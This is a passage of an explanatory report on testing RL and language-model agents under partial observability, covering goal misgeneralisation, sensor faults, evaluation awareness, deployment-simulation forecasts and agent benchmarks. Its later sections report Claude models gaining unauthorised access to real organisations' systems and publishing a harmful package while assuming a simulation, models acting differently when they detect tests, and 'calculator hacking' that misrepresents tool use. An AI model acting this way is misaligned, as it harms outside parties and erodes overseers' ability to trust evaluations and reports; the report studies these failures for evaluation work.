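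*When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) considers a harder case, in which a new situation can produce the same observations as an old one.

### Why the training score favours the wrong strategy

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which finds the otters in 95% of zoos, or follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. With enough practice, it can read every map in the training zoos, so reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map, which scores 100% in training. If the robot can read only 80% of new maps correctly, using the map will score 15 points lower than looking through the windows in new zoos.

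Ghosh and colleagues tested agents on an image-guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. An agent trained on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept giving the same wrong label when it misjudged a new image. The researchers compared it with two variants. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three had the same training score, but both variants did better than the DQN agent on new images.

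A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each agent's first guess is right for 90% of new images.

| What the agent does after a wrong first guess | Average score |
|---|---|
| Repeats the same label | −2.00 |
| Guesses at random among all ten labels | −0.88 |
| Works down its list, in an order no better than chance | −0.50 |
| Works down its list, and the second label is always right | −0.10 |

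The agent never needed a second guess for an image it had learned perfectly, so it had no reason during training to learn what to do after a mistake. An evaluator can test for this fault by checking whether a policy repeats an action that has just failed.

Without memory, the agent can't keep track of the labels it has tried, so the best it can do is guess at random in the right proportions. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with no limit on guesses, it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two labels have chances of 90% and 10%, it should pick them 75% and 25% of the time, which leads to 0.6 wrong guesses on average. Testers often switch off a policy's randomness to get cleaner results, but in a case like this they would be testing a worse policy than the one that will be deployed.

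### What later work found

Ghosh and colleagues turned the argument into a training method, LEEP, and tested it on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. On new levels, it beat the standard algorithm PPO in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of the maze game, LEEP also avoided a problem seen in PPO, whose test score fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from.

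In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) found that a policy trained only to explore mazes did almost as well in new mazes as in the 200 it had trained on, with a gap of 1.7%. The gap was 38.8% for a policy trained to reach the goal. Their method trains several goal-seeking policies, follows them when they agree and explores when they don't. It solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method.

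Exploration does not always help. *Explore-Go* (2024) added a phase of pure exploration to training and found signs of better test scores in only a few Procgen games. The paper suggests its exploring agent may have been weak. Its result doesn't contradict the benefit of exploring at test time rather than during training.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested the same principle on policies trained from recordings. Most such methods are cautious and penalise actions the recordings do not cover. Ni and colleagues instead trained a policy with memory to do well on average over an ensemble of models that fit the recordings. On 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it achieved the best results yet on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

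A choice between two slot machines, only one of which appears in the recordings, shows what a policy can gain or lose by exploring. The recorded machine pays 1 point half the time, so a cautious policy that plays only that machine earns an average of 50 points in 100 plays. A less cautious policy first plays the other machine ten times. If that is enough to tell which machine is better, the policy uses the better one for the remaining 90 plays. It averages 47 points in total if the unknown machine pays 20% of the time and 80 points if it pays 80% of the time. Exploring risks little here because no single play can do much harm, but a hospital could not count on that.

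*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the argument to language models that reason in text. If the model can learn the right answers to its training problems, the best policy in training is to give them directly. So training won't necessarily teach the model to recheck doubtful steps, which would help on new problems.

### Policies that pass the test with the wrong goal

New test conditions reveal a fault only if they change something the fault depends on. CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward for collecting a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well policies cope with new levels, and a tester can generate as many as needed. The coin is always at the far right, so a policy that seeks the coin and one that merely runs right get the same score, however many levels the tester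 uses.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to test whether their agent had learned to reach it or to reach the end of the level. The agent still jumped over obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation: the policy keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal.

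Even after the coin has moved, the score alone can hide that an agent has learned to run right rather than pursue the coin, because an agent running right often bumps into it. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent still collected the coin in 59% of the changed levels. An evaluator could mistake that for the score of an agent that pursues the coin but often fails to reach it in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible, to account for chance contact. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

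The researchers also tested what the agent was heading for instead of the coin. In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall or just to go right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. But the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, so a tester relying on them would have wrongly concluded that the policy was heading for the wall.

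A little variety in training can prevent the problem, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels largely fixed it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was always near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to considerably enlarge the area where it could appear before the agent stopped relying on position.

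*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions in the training levels may not be enough to teach a policy the intended goal. Suppose a mouse is trained to reach cheese, the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, and no level is worth more than 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may well produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse will fail almost every time. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until exceptions made up about 10% of training levels in two games and about 1% in a third.

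They also tried methods that look for the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner game, these methods worked when 1% of the levels were exceptions. But they depend on a good estimate of that score, and in a game with keys and chests, one did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were biased.

### Memorised observation sequences

A policy with memory can also pass by recognising the training situation from its first few observations and then repeating what worked there. Zisselman and colleagues showed this with mazes whose walls and goal were invisible. A recurrent policy trained on 128 of them solved 85% of those mazes, apparently by bumping into walls until it had identified the maze. In new mazes, it did about as well as a policy that moved at random.

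Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, found the same in simulated computer networks.

| Training | Score on training layouts | Score on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed layouts | 195 ± 5 | Failed on 100 new layouts |
| A new layout every episode | 167 ± 5 | 167 ± 5 |

With only four layouts, the same sequences of observations recurred, so the policy could memorise which action to take after each. New episodes in those layouts would have given a score of about 195 again. The 28-point difference between the two training scores doesn't measure how much better the first policy was, even in training, because the four layouts may have been easier than average.

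### When the sensors change

A policy can also fail in a familiar situation because its sensors have changed. In a POMDP, a sensor fault alters the observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), whereas a new situation alters the starting state, the transitions or the rewards. In the two-door problem, the drop in hearing accuracy was a sensor change, but a tiger that was more often in the left-hand room would be a new situation. An evaluator should test sensor changes and new situations separately, because a better microphone would help only with sensor changes.

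Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, tested policies on three simulated robots with degraded observations and with changed dynamics. In the sensor tests, they added noise to the observations or blanked them out with a probability of 20% at each step. In five of the six tests, a policy without memory scored less than half as much as one that saw the full state. In the dynamics tests, they trained policies on robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping, and tested them at 1.0 and 2.0 times. The policy without memory matched the full-state policy on two of the three robots at 1.0, which is between the training values, but fell short on all three at 2.0, which is outside their range. A single average over all these tests would have hidden that noisy or missing observations were the main weakness.

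Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, use a more detailed model of failure. Each sensor switches at random between working and failed, and so does each group of sensors, as might happen if the group shared a power line. A reading gets through only if both the sensor and its group are working. A part that fails with probability f at each step and recovers with probability r works for a share r ÷ (f + r) of the time. The experiments used f = 0.01 and r = 0.9 for single sensors, and f = 0.55 and r = 0.9 for each of three groups, so

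share of readings received = (0.9 ÷ 0.91) × (0.9 ÷ 1.45) ≈ 0.61

The policy received a zero for each missing reading, along with a flag to show that it was missing.

Several kinds of network were trained on four simulated walking and running robots. One was a plain network without memory. Three others (GRU, LRU and LinOSS) carried a recurrent state from step to step. The rest were transformers. The standard transformer used a window of recent observations, GTrXL also stored its own past states, and UniTS mostly processed each sensor's readings separately before combining them.

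When all sensors worked, the plain network often scored highest. Every network lost reward when sensors failed, and the plain network lost the most on average. The recurrent networks and GTrXL were rarely much better, and UniTS did poorly throughout. The standard transformer had the highest median score on all four robots. But Jeen and colleagues found that a GRU handled missing observations better than a transformer, so neither ranking reliably predicts results on another task.

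The failures in these experiments were also short. A group that recovers with probability 0.9 at each step is out for only 1.1 steps on average, although Vogt-Lowell and colleagues describe the failures as persistent. In about nine out of ten steps when a group was out, the policy had received that group's reading one step earlier. A group with f = 0.0061 and r = 0.01 would work for the same share of the time, but its outages would last 100 steps on average, long enough to leave none of its good readings in a 16-step window. Testers should therefore vary the length of outages as well as the share of missing readings.

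The same study gives an upper limit on the expected loss for a policy that acts on the current observation:

expected loss ≤ (L_Q × L_π) ÷ (1 − γ) × Σᵢ (1 − uᵢ) hᵢ

Here uᵢ is the share of time that sensor i works, and hᵢ is the average size of its reading. L_π measures how strongly the policy's actions respond to a change in its observations, L_Q measures how strongly future reward responds to a change in action, and γ is the discount factor. A sensor that fails twice as much of the time adds twice as much to the limit. Longer outages leave this limit on the average unchanged but allow larger losses in an unlucky run. The result assumes that failures are independent of what the robot is doing. A foot sensor that cuts out on hard landings would violate this assumption and fail when the robot needed it.

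The policies in these experiments had trained with the same pattern of failures, and flags marked the unreliable readings. A deployed policy may have neither advantage. A drifting sensor, for example, keeps sending plausible readings. If a joint sensor's error grows by 0.01 degrees a minute, it will reach 4.8 degrees after an eight-hour shift but only 0.05 degrees by the end of a five-minute test. The tester can instead add the full 4.8 degrees at the start of an episode.

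### How to build held-out conditions

Held-out episodes are a weak test if they come from the same situations as the training episodes. Suppose a team records 50 episodes in each of 25 kitchens. If it sets aside a random fifth of the episodes, nearly every kitchen will appear in both training and testing, and a policy that has memorised the kitchens will pass. The team should set aside five whole kitchens instead. The unit to hold out is whatever stays fixed during an episode and will be new in use, for example a hospital in medicine or a level in a game. Even whole new levels are not enough if they all share an accidental pattern, as in CoinRun, so the tester also has to break such patterns deliberately.

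The cause of a failure is easiest to see if only one factor changes at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each mouse on 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, moving only the cheese. The results form a map of where in the maze the cheese has to be for the mouse to find it. For a quantity such as mass or brightness, the tester should include values both between and beyond those used in training, as Jeen and colleagues did.

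Some faults appear only when two factors change together. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of episodes in familiar kitchens, and either a partly blocked camera or a new kitchen alone reduces this to 85%. With both changes, the robot might succeed in only 50% of episodes, rather than the 75% expected if the losses added up, because it had been relying on its knowledge of the familiar kitchens to fill in what the camera missed. The combinations most likely to occur in use are therefore worth testing after the single-factor tests.

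The report should give the result for the worst group alongside the mean. If the robot succeeds in 95%, 90%, 90%, 85% and 30% of its episodes in the five held-out kitchens, the mean of 78% describes none of them well. With 50 episodes in each kitchen, treating all 250 as independent gives the mean a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which is too small. Calculating the standard error from the differences between kitchens gives 12 points, and running more episodes in the same five kitchens would hardly reduce that error.

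A low score in one group may reflect the test conditions rather than a weakness in the policy. Some of the mazes in the study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues had no solution, so the tester should compare each group's score with what a fair reference policy achieves there. The lowest score may also be due to chance. If a policy succeeds 90% of the time everywhere and the tester runs ten episodes in each of 20 groups, there is a 77% chance that at least one group will show seven successes or fewer. The tester should retest the lowest-scoring group with fresh episodes and report both results.

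## Predict how language-model agents will behave after release

A language-model agent that repairs a company's software observes only its prompt, the outputs of the tools it has called and any notes it has kept. From these it has to infer whether the server behind a tool is live, whether anyone has permitted the change it is about to make, and whether it is being tested. Unlike a walking robot, a language model can notice that a task looks like a test, and may then behave differently than it would after release.

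### When a model recognises the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of episodes when it takes the situation for a test and in 2% when it does not. If it recognises 99% of test episodes and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its failure rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.12% in the test

0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% = 1.9% in use

The same policy fails 16 times as often in deployment as in testing because the cues that make it act cautiously rarely appear in deployment. Running more test episodes of the same kind would only measure the 0.12% test failure rate more precisely. Tests can also overestimate the failure rate, since a model that treats its situation as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

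Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking twelve models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

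A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, and even if it does, it may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five changed how often they complied with requests by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be observed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that, across 37 open models, how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in them. Still, awareness of a test can affect behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a model's internal activations made its outputs more like those in deployment. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model wrote so often about being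 tested that the results would be unreliable.

An evaluator therefore can't infer from a detection score how wrong a safety score is. The error depends on how much the model's behaviour changes, and the most direct way to measure that change is to compare its behaviour in the test and in real use.

### Forecasting a release from old conversations

Safety tests traditionally use prompts written or chosen for their difficulty. Such prompts can show that a failure is possible but give little idea of how often it will happen. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), starts from ordinary conversations instead.

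Evaluators pick random user messages from recent conversations with a model already in use and delete everything after each one. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model with fixed grading instructions counts the familiar kinds. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of that fault's rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same graders examine real conversations with it, so anyone with access to the data can check the forecast.

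This is a replay test because the new model's reply doesn't affect what the user writes next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply mainly to ordinary ChatGPT use.

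The strictest trial was on GPT-5.4. The researchers had it continue conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and from these they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. They froze the forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts included a software update made after GPT-5.4's release, so they were not strictly made before the release.

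In this trial and in retrospective forecasts for earlier releases, simulation usually predicted correctly whether a fault would become more or less common. Among tracked faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 84% of cases. For the subset of these faults involving types of forbidden content that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, simulation was right in 92% of cases and the existing tests in 54%.

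A harder baseline to beat is the forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, simulation came closer to the real rate than this forecast did for 11 of the 20 faults, but it was no more accurate on average by the researchers' pre-chosen measure. It was closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the other 9. The method is therefore better at warning of a large change than at improving the estimate for a stable fault, though an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which faults will change.

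Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 comparisons. However, some faults are far more common than others, so a forecast of no change would probably also correlate strongly with the actual rates.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

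To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. This divides the error into two factors:

real rate ÷ forecast = (real rate ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ forecast)

The factor in the first brackets compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it captures differences between the simulation and the real service. The other factor captures differences between GPT-5.2's conversations and GPT-5.4's. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulation had copied the service perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause of the simulation errors was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since corrected it.

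That is encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the rates also changed within each deployment, typically by more than they did between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer should therefore use the most recent conversations and expect even a good forecast to become outdated.

The audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is the only new misbehaviour the researchers know of in the period, so it's weak evidence that the audit would catch the next one. Rare failures are even harder to catch. One that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would occur about ten times in 100 million real conversations.

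Outside researchers can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data.

### Do the simulated conversations look like tests?

The researchers checked for evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2.

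| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, calls the episode a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model reasons about how it is being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| The model writes that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. Traditional tests were easy to spot from signs such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

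In this check, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but in a real forecast a new model continues an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seems to others depends partly on which model wrote it. The effect persisted after they regenerated up to the last nine messages. A new model might therefore notice that the earlier replies in a conversation were not its own. The awareness check is worth repeating with conversations that a different model began.

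### Simulating tools and the world behind them

An agent may call hundreds of tools, and the results depend on files, servers and accounts outside the conversation. Testing an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Evaluators can instead have another language model invent the tool outputs, but these outputs can easily look false.

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to test ways of making simulated tool results more realistic. They gave the simulating model the original session, so that it could return the recorded result when the new agent made the same call. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the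 real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases without these aids and in 49.5% with all of them; random guessing would give 50%.

The researchers had adjusted the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still see a difference. The recorded session also helps less when the new agent departs from it, as a more capable agent often will. In a closed-loop test of a coding agent, realistic tool outputs may therefore be hardest to produce when the agent behaves in new ways.

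In a similar comparison at the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*) had a language model summarise the tasks from the institute's real coding sessions, then ran those tasks again in a simulated workplace. They showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

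The same simulation was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The models could still tell these sessions from ordinary coding, often because the task was so sensitive. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish between awareness of being tested that comes from an unrealistic environment and awareness that comes from the task itself. Better tool outputs can reduce only the first kind. If real users gave the model the same sensitive tasks, it would presumably suspect a test just as often, and the test would still be a fair guide to its behavior after release. But there is little real use of this kind to compare with.

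The institute found no confirmed sabotage by the four models it tested. The newest, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. These results can't rule out a model that sabotages work only when confident that nobody is checking. Replaying ordinary conversations can't rule this out either, because they contain few opportunities for serious harm.

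### When a supposed simulation was real

In 2026, several Claude models were told that their surroundings were simulated, but the systems they reached were real, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside company. Each had to find a secret belonging to a fictional target. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The prompts also didn't list which systems were part of the exercise. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, also published a harmful package in a public software repository.

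Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In that account, the models had acted on a false belief that was arguably reasonable given their instructions. By September, Anthropic had found the fourth incident and changed its view of the others, describing the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

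Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet was real, including real domain names. It once wrote that a website's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise.

Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The fresh copies drew better conclusions from the same outputs, so missing information was not the main reason for Mythos 5's mistake.

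### What changed when the evidence changed

Anthropic also edited what the models had seen in the recorded episodes, then restarted the models from points in those episodes. This applies the test of memory by altered history to a language model.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Add clues that the systems are real | Says they may be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but acts outside the exercise about as often (around 45%) |
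| Mythos 5 | State outright that a system is on the public internet | Never continues with the original plan, though 22% of runs look for a simulated way to carry it out |
| Internal research model | Replace a real company's name and details with invented ones | Stops in 0% of runs instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Insert a statement in its reasoning that the situation is real | Stops in every run |
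| Opus 4.7 | Add a record of a long-established business | Acts against the company in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Add a notice that access is not permitted | Acts in 23% of runs, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Add an operator's instruction that prohibits access | Never acts |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Evidence about permission did make a difference, because the model's mistake was about that hidden variable. It had wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part, and almost never questioned this.

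The internal research model seemed the most reassuring in July because it stopped on its own once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome was probably luck. A single recorded episode is weak evidence about a policy that acts partly at random.

The timing of a reminder also mattered. When a message saying that only the named systems were in scope came immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of runs. When the same message came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40%, even though the message was still in its history. An evaluator who checks whether a model obeys an instruction should therefore also check whether it still obeys several actions later.

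### Wrong belief or recklessness?

The distinction matters because a model that is merely misinformed needs a correct prompt and better evidence, while a reckless model needs different training or limits on what it can do.

If b is the probability that a target is real, G the value of completing the exercise and H the harm of attacking a real organisation, then continuing is worth

(1 − b) × G − b × H

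If the harm H from acting on a real target is a thousand times the value G of the exercise, continuing is worthwhile only when the probability b that the target is real is below about 0.1%. When Anthropic paused one replay and asked, Mythos 5 put that probability at 5%. It lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less, when asked why it was carrying on. Even at 1%, the expected net loss from continuing would be about nine times the value of the exercise. If the model's figures reflected its belief, it should have stopped or looked for better evidence. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although checking would have done far less harm than guessing wrong.

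The edited episodes are also evidence that Mythos 5 was reckless. Making it more likely to say that the systems were real did not make it act more cautiously, as it should have if a wrong belief fully explained its behavior. Belief still had some effect, since the model abandoned its plan when told outright that a system was real. The most plausible reading is that it would stop only if it was nearly certain of harm.

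Mistaken beliefs explain more of the behavior in the other two cases. The internal research model did test its surroundings at length, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. But its reasoning also favored conclusions that let it continue, and the lack of an accepted way to give up may have contributed. When Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of losing its original target. The command is similar to the option of leaving both doors shut in the two-door problem, where a policy without that option must eventually take a risk.

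One reason for caution is that the replays began partway through episodes in which the models were already misbehaving, which may have made them more likely to continue. Another is that the models' answers to questions changed with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers that it was told would stay private, compared with 13% otherwise. The fact that its actions hardly changed is stronger evidence than any statement about what it believed.

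### Why earlier tests missed it

Anthropic later built a fully simulated version of the situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

The improvement is large, but these percentages do not predict behaviour after release. An automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions, and nobody knows how often real work would produce a similar situation. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. The newer models reached this conclusion less often, and were less likely to do harm when they did. An evaluator most needs to know how often they would wrongly reach it in a real system, and a simulation can't measure that directly.

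Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its tests also did not adequately cover episodes lasting thousands of turns, and the Mythos 5 episode lasted nearly 1,900 actions. Training may have made matters worse, because many of the training environments were simulations and a model that concluded it was in one had usually been right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, it used that conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest actions.

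Anthropic had one faint warning before release. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out those training tasks. The small difference in average score may have reflected a much larger difference in situations the tests did not include.

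### Agent rankings under noise and change

Several tests from 2026 add difficulties that ordinary agent benchmarks leave out. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces a grid game in which an agent must collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it, and it sees some of them incorrectly. Some tiles follow undisclosed rules, dangers spread, and partway through a long game the agent's movements become less reliable. The table gives the share of games won.

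| Model | 6 × 6 grid | 8 × 8 grid | 10 × 10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that rankings are unstable because the best model changes with the size of the grid, but each figure comes from 50 games and has a margin of about 13 points either way. Gemini 3 Pro leads by one game on the smallest grid, and 50 games are too few to rank the other leading models either. The researchers also varied one difficulty at a time, with five games per setting. Some models seemed to improve with moderate noise, but one game more or less would change those results by 20 points.

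The game has no fair reference score, so it's unclear how many losses better play could have prevented. By default only two keys lie on the grid. The third must come from a hidden square or from a rule tile, which produces a key at most half the time, so some losses may be due to bad luck.

Long tasks can separate agents that look equal on short ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) had nine models follow a chain of links, each visible only after the agent had inspected the one before. GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with four steps, but 20%, 67% and 87% of the time with eight. Current agents complete much longer tasks than these older models, but independent errors that can't be undone still add up. With such errors, agents that get 99% and 99.9% of steps right succeed on 90% and 99% of ten-step tasks, but on 13% and 82% of 200-step tasks.

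Agents can fail in a different way when their tools change. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents worked out how unfamiliar tools behaved and kept track of what they had learned. When the tools' behaviour changed, they often searched through every possibility instead of using that knowledge to deduce the new rules, so, as in the stock-ordering task, having the right information did not ensure a good decision.

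The clearest evidence on rankings comes from *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which added faults to existing benchmarks but was designed to keep every task solvable. Some faults were in the user's messages, such as contradictory instructions, and others in the tools, such as failed calls or wrong results. Success fell by 20.8% on average. The table shows success rates on simulated customer-service tasks for five models that reason before acting.

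| Model | No added noise | Noisy users | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Noisy tools did more damage than noisy users. A model can often guess what a confused user meant, but it may have no other way to get the information a failed tool would have returned.

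Model rankings with and without tool noise were fairly similar overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 across all 25 configurations in the study. But the order at the top changed, as Qwen3-Max lost its lead and the five models in the table ended up within 0.05 of one another. As with driving benchmarks and robot simulators, the standard test was good at identifying weak candidates but much less useful for choosing between strong ones.

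The better choice between the top two depends on how often tools fail in use. If a share w of tasks meets noise like this, Qwen3-Max scores 0.87 − 0.31w and GPT-5.2 scores 0.81 − 0.20w, so GPT-5.2 scores higher when w exceeds about 55%. Wang and colleagues tuned the noise to be as damaging as possible to a strong model, so everyday faults are probably milder. A developer can estimate how often faults occur from the previous release's tool logs, then rerun both models with faults copied from those logs.

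## Decide whether to keep the policy fixed, let it adapt or make it stop

Once tests have shown where a policy does well and badly, its developers must decide how it should respond when its surroundings differ from those in the tests. The policy can continue unchanged, adjust through its memory, have its parameters updated by further training, or stop and ask a person, and developers need different evidence to justify each option.

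| Option | What can change in use | What the evaluation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with no memory of its surroundings | Nothing | The score holds in every condition expected in use |
| Frozen, adapting through memory | The memory, and through it the actions | The policy recognises the condition soon enough, and its mistakes until then are affordable |
| Retrained after deployment | The parameters | Each new version passes the old tests, including those for rare conditions and memory |
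| Stopping or asking for help | Who or what is in control | The trigger catches failures without too many false alarms, the stopped state is safe, and the helper answers correctly |

In the two-door listening problem, the policy that always waits for a lead of three belongs in the top row, because its counter tracks the tiger's location but not the accuracy of the hearing. In the noisier building, where this policy scores −4.43, retraining would help a little and leaving both doors shut would help more. A policy that estimates the accuracy of the hearing from how often the sounds disagree can adapt without retraining. Most deployed systems combine several options. For example, a driverless car may receive regular software updates and also be able to pull over or contact a remote assistant.

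### Adapting through memory

A frozen policy can adapt to a hidden condition if its history contains evidence of that condition and it was trained to use that evidence. Gao and colleagues tested this with robots that repeat a task several times. In a simulated pushing task, the robot has six attempts to make a cube slide to a stop inside a marked area. The cube's friction differs between episodes and the robot can't observe it directly, so it has to infer it from how far the cube slid on earlier attempts. In one episode, the second push sent the cube too far and the third not far enough. On the fourth attempt, the network's attention was mainly on those two results, and the push succeeded.

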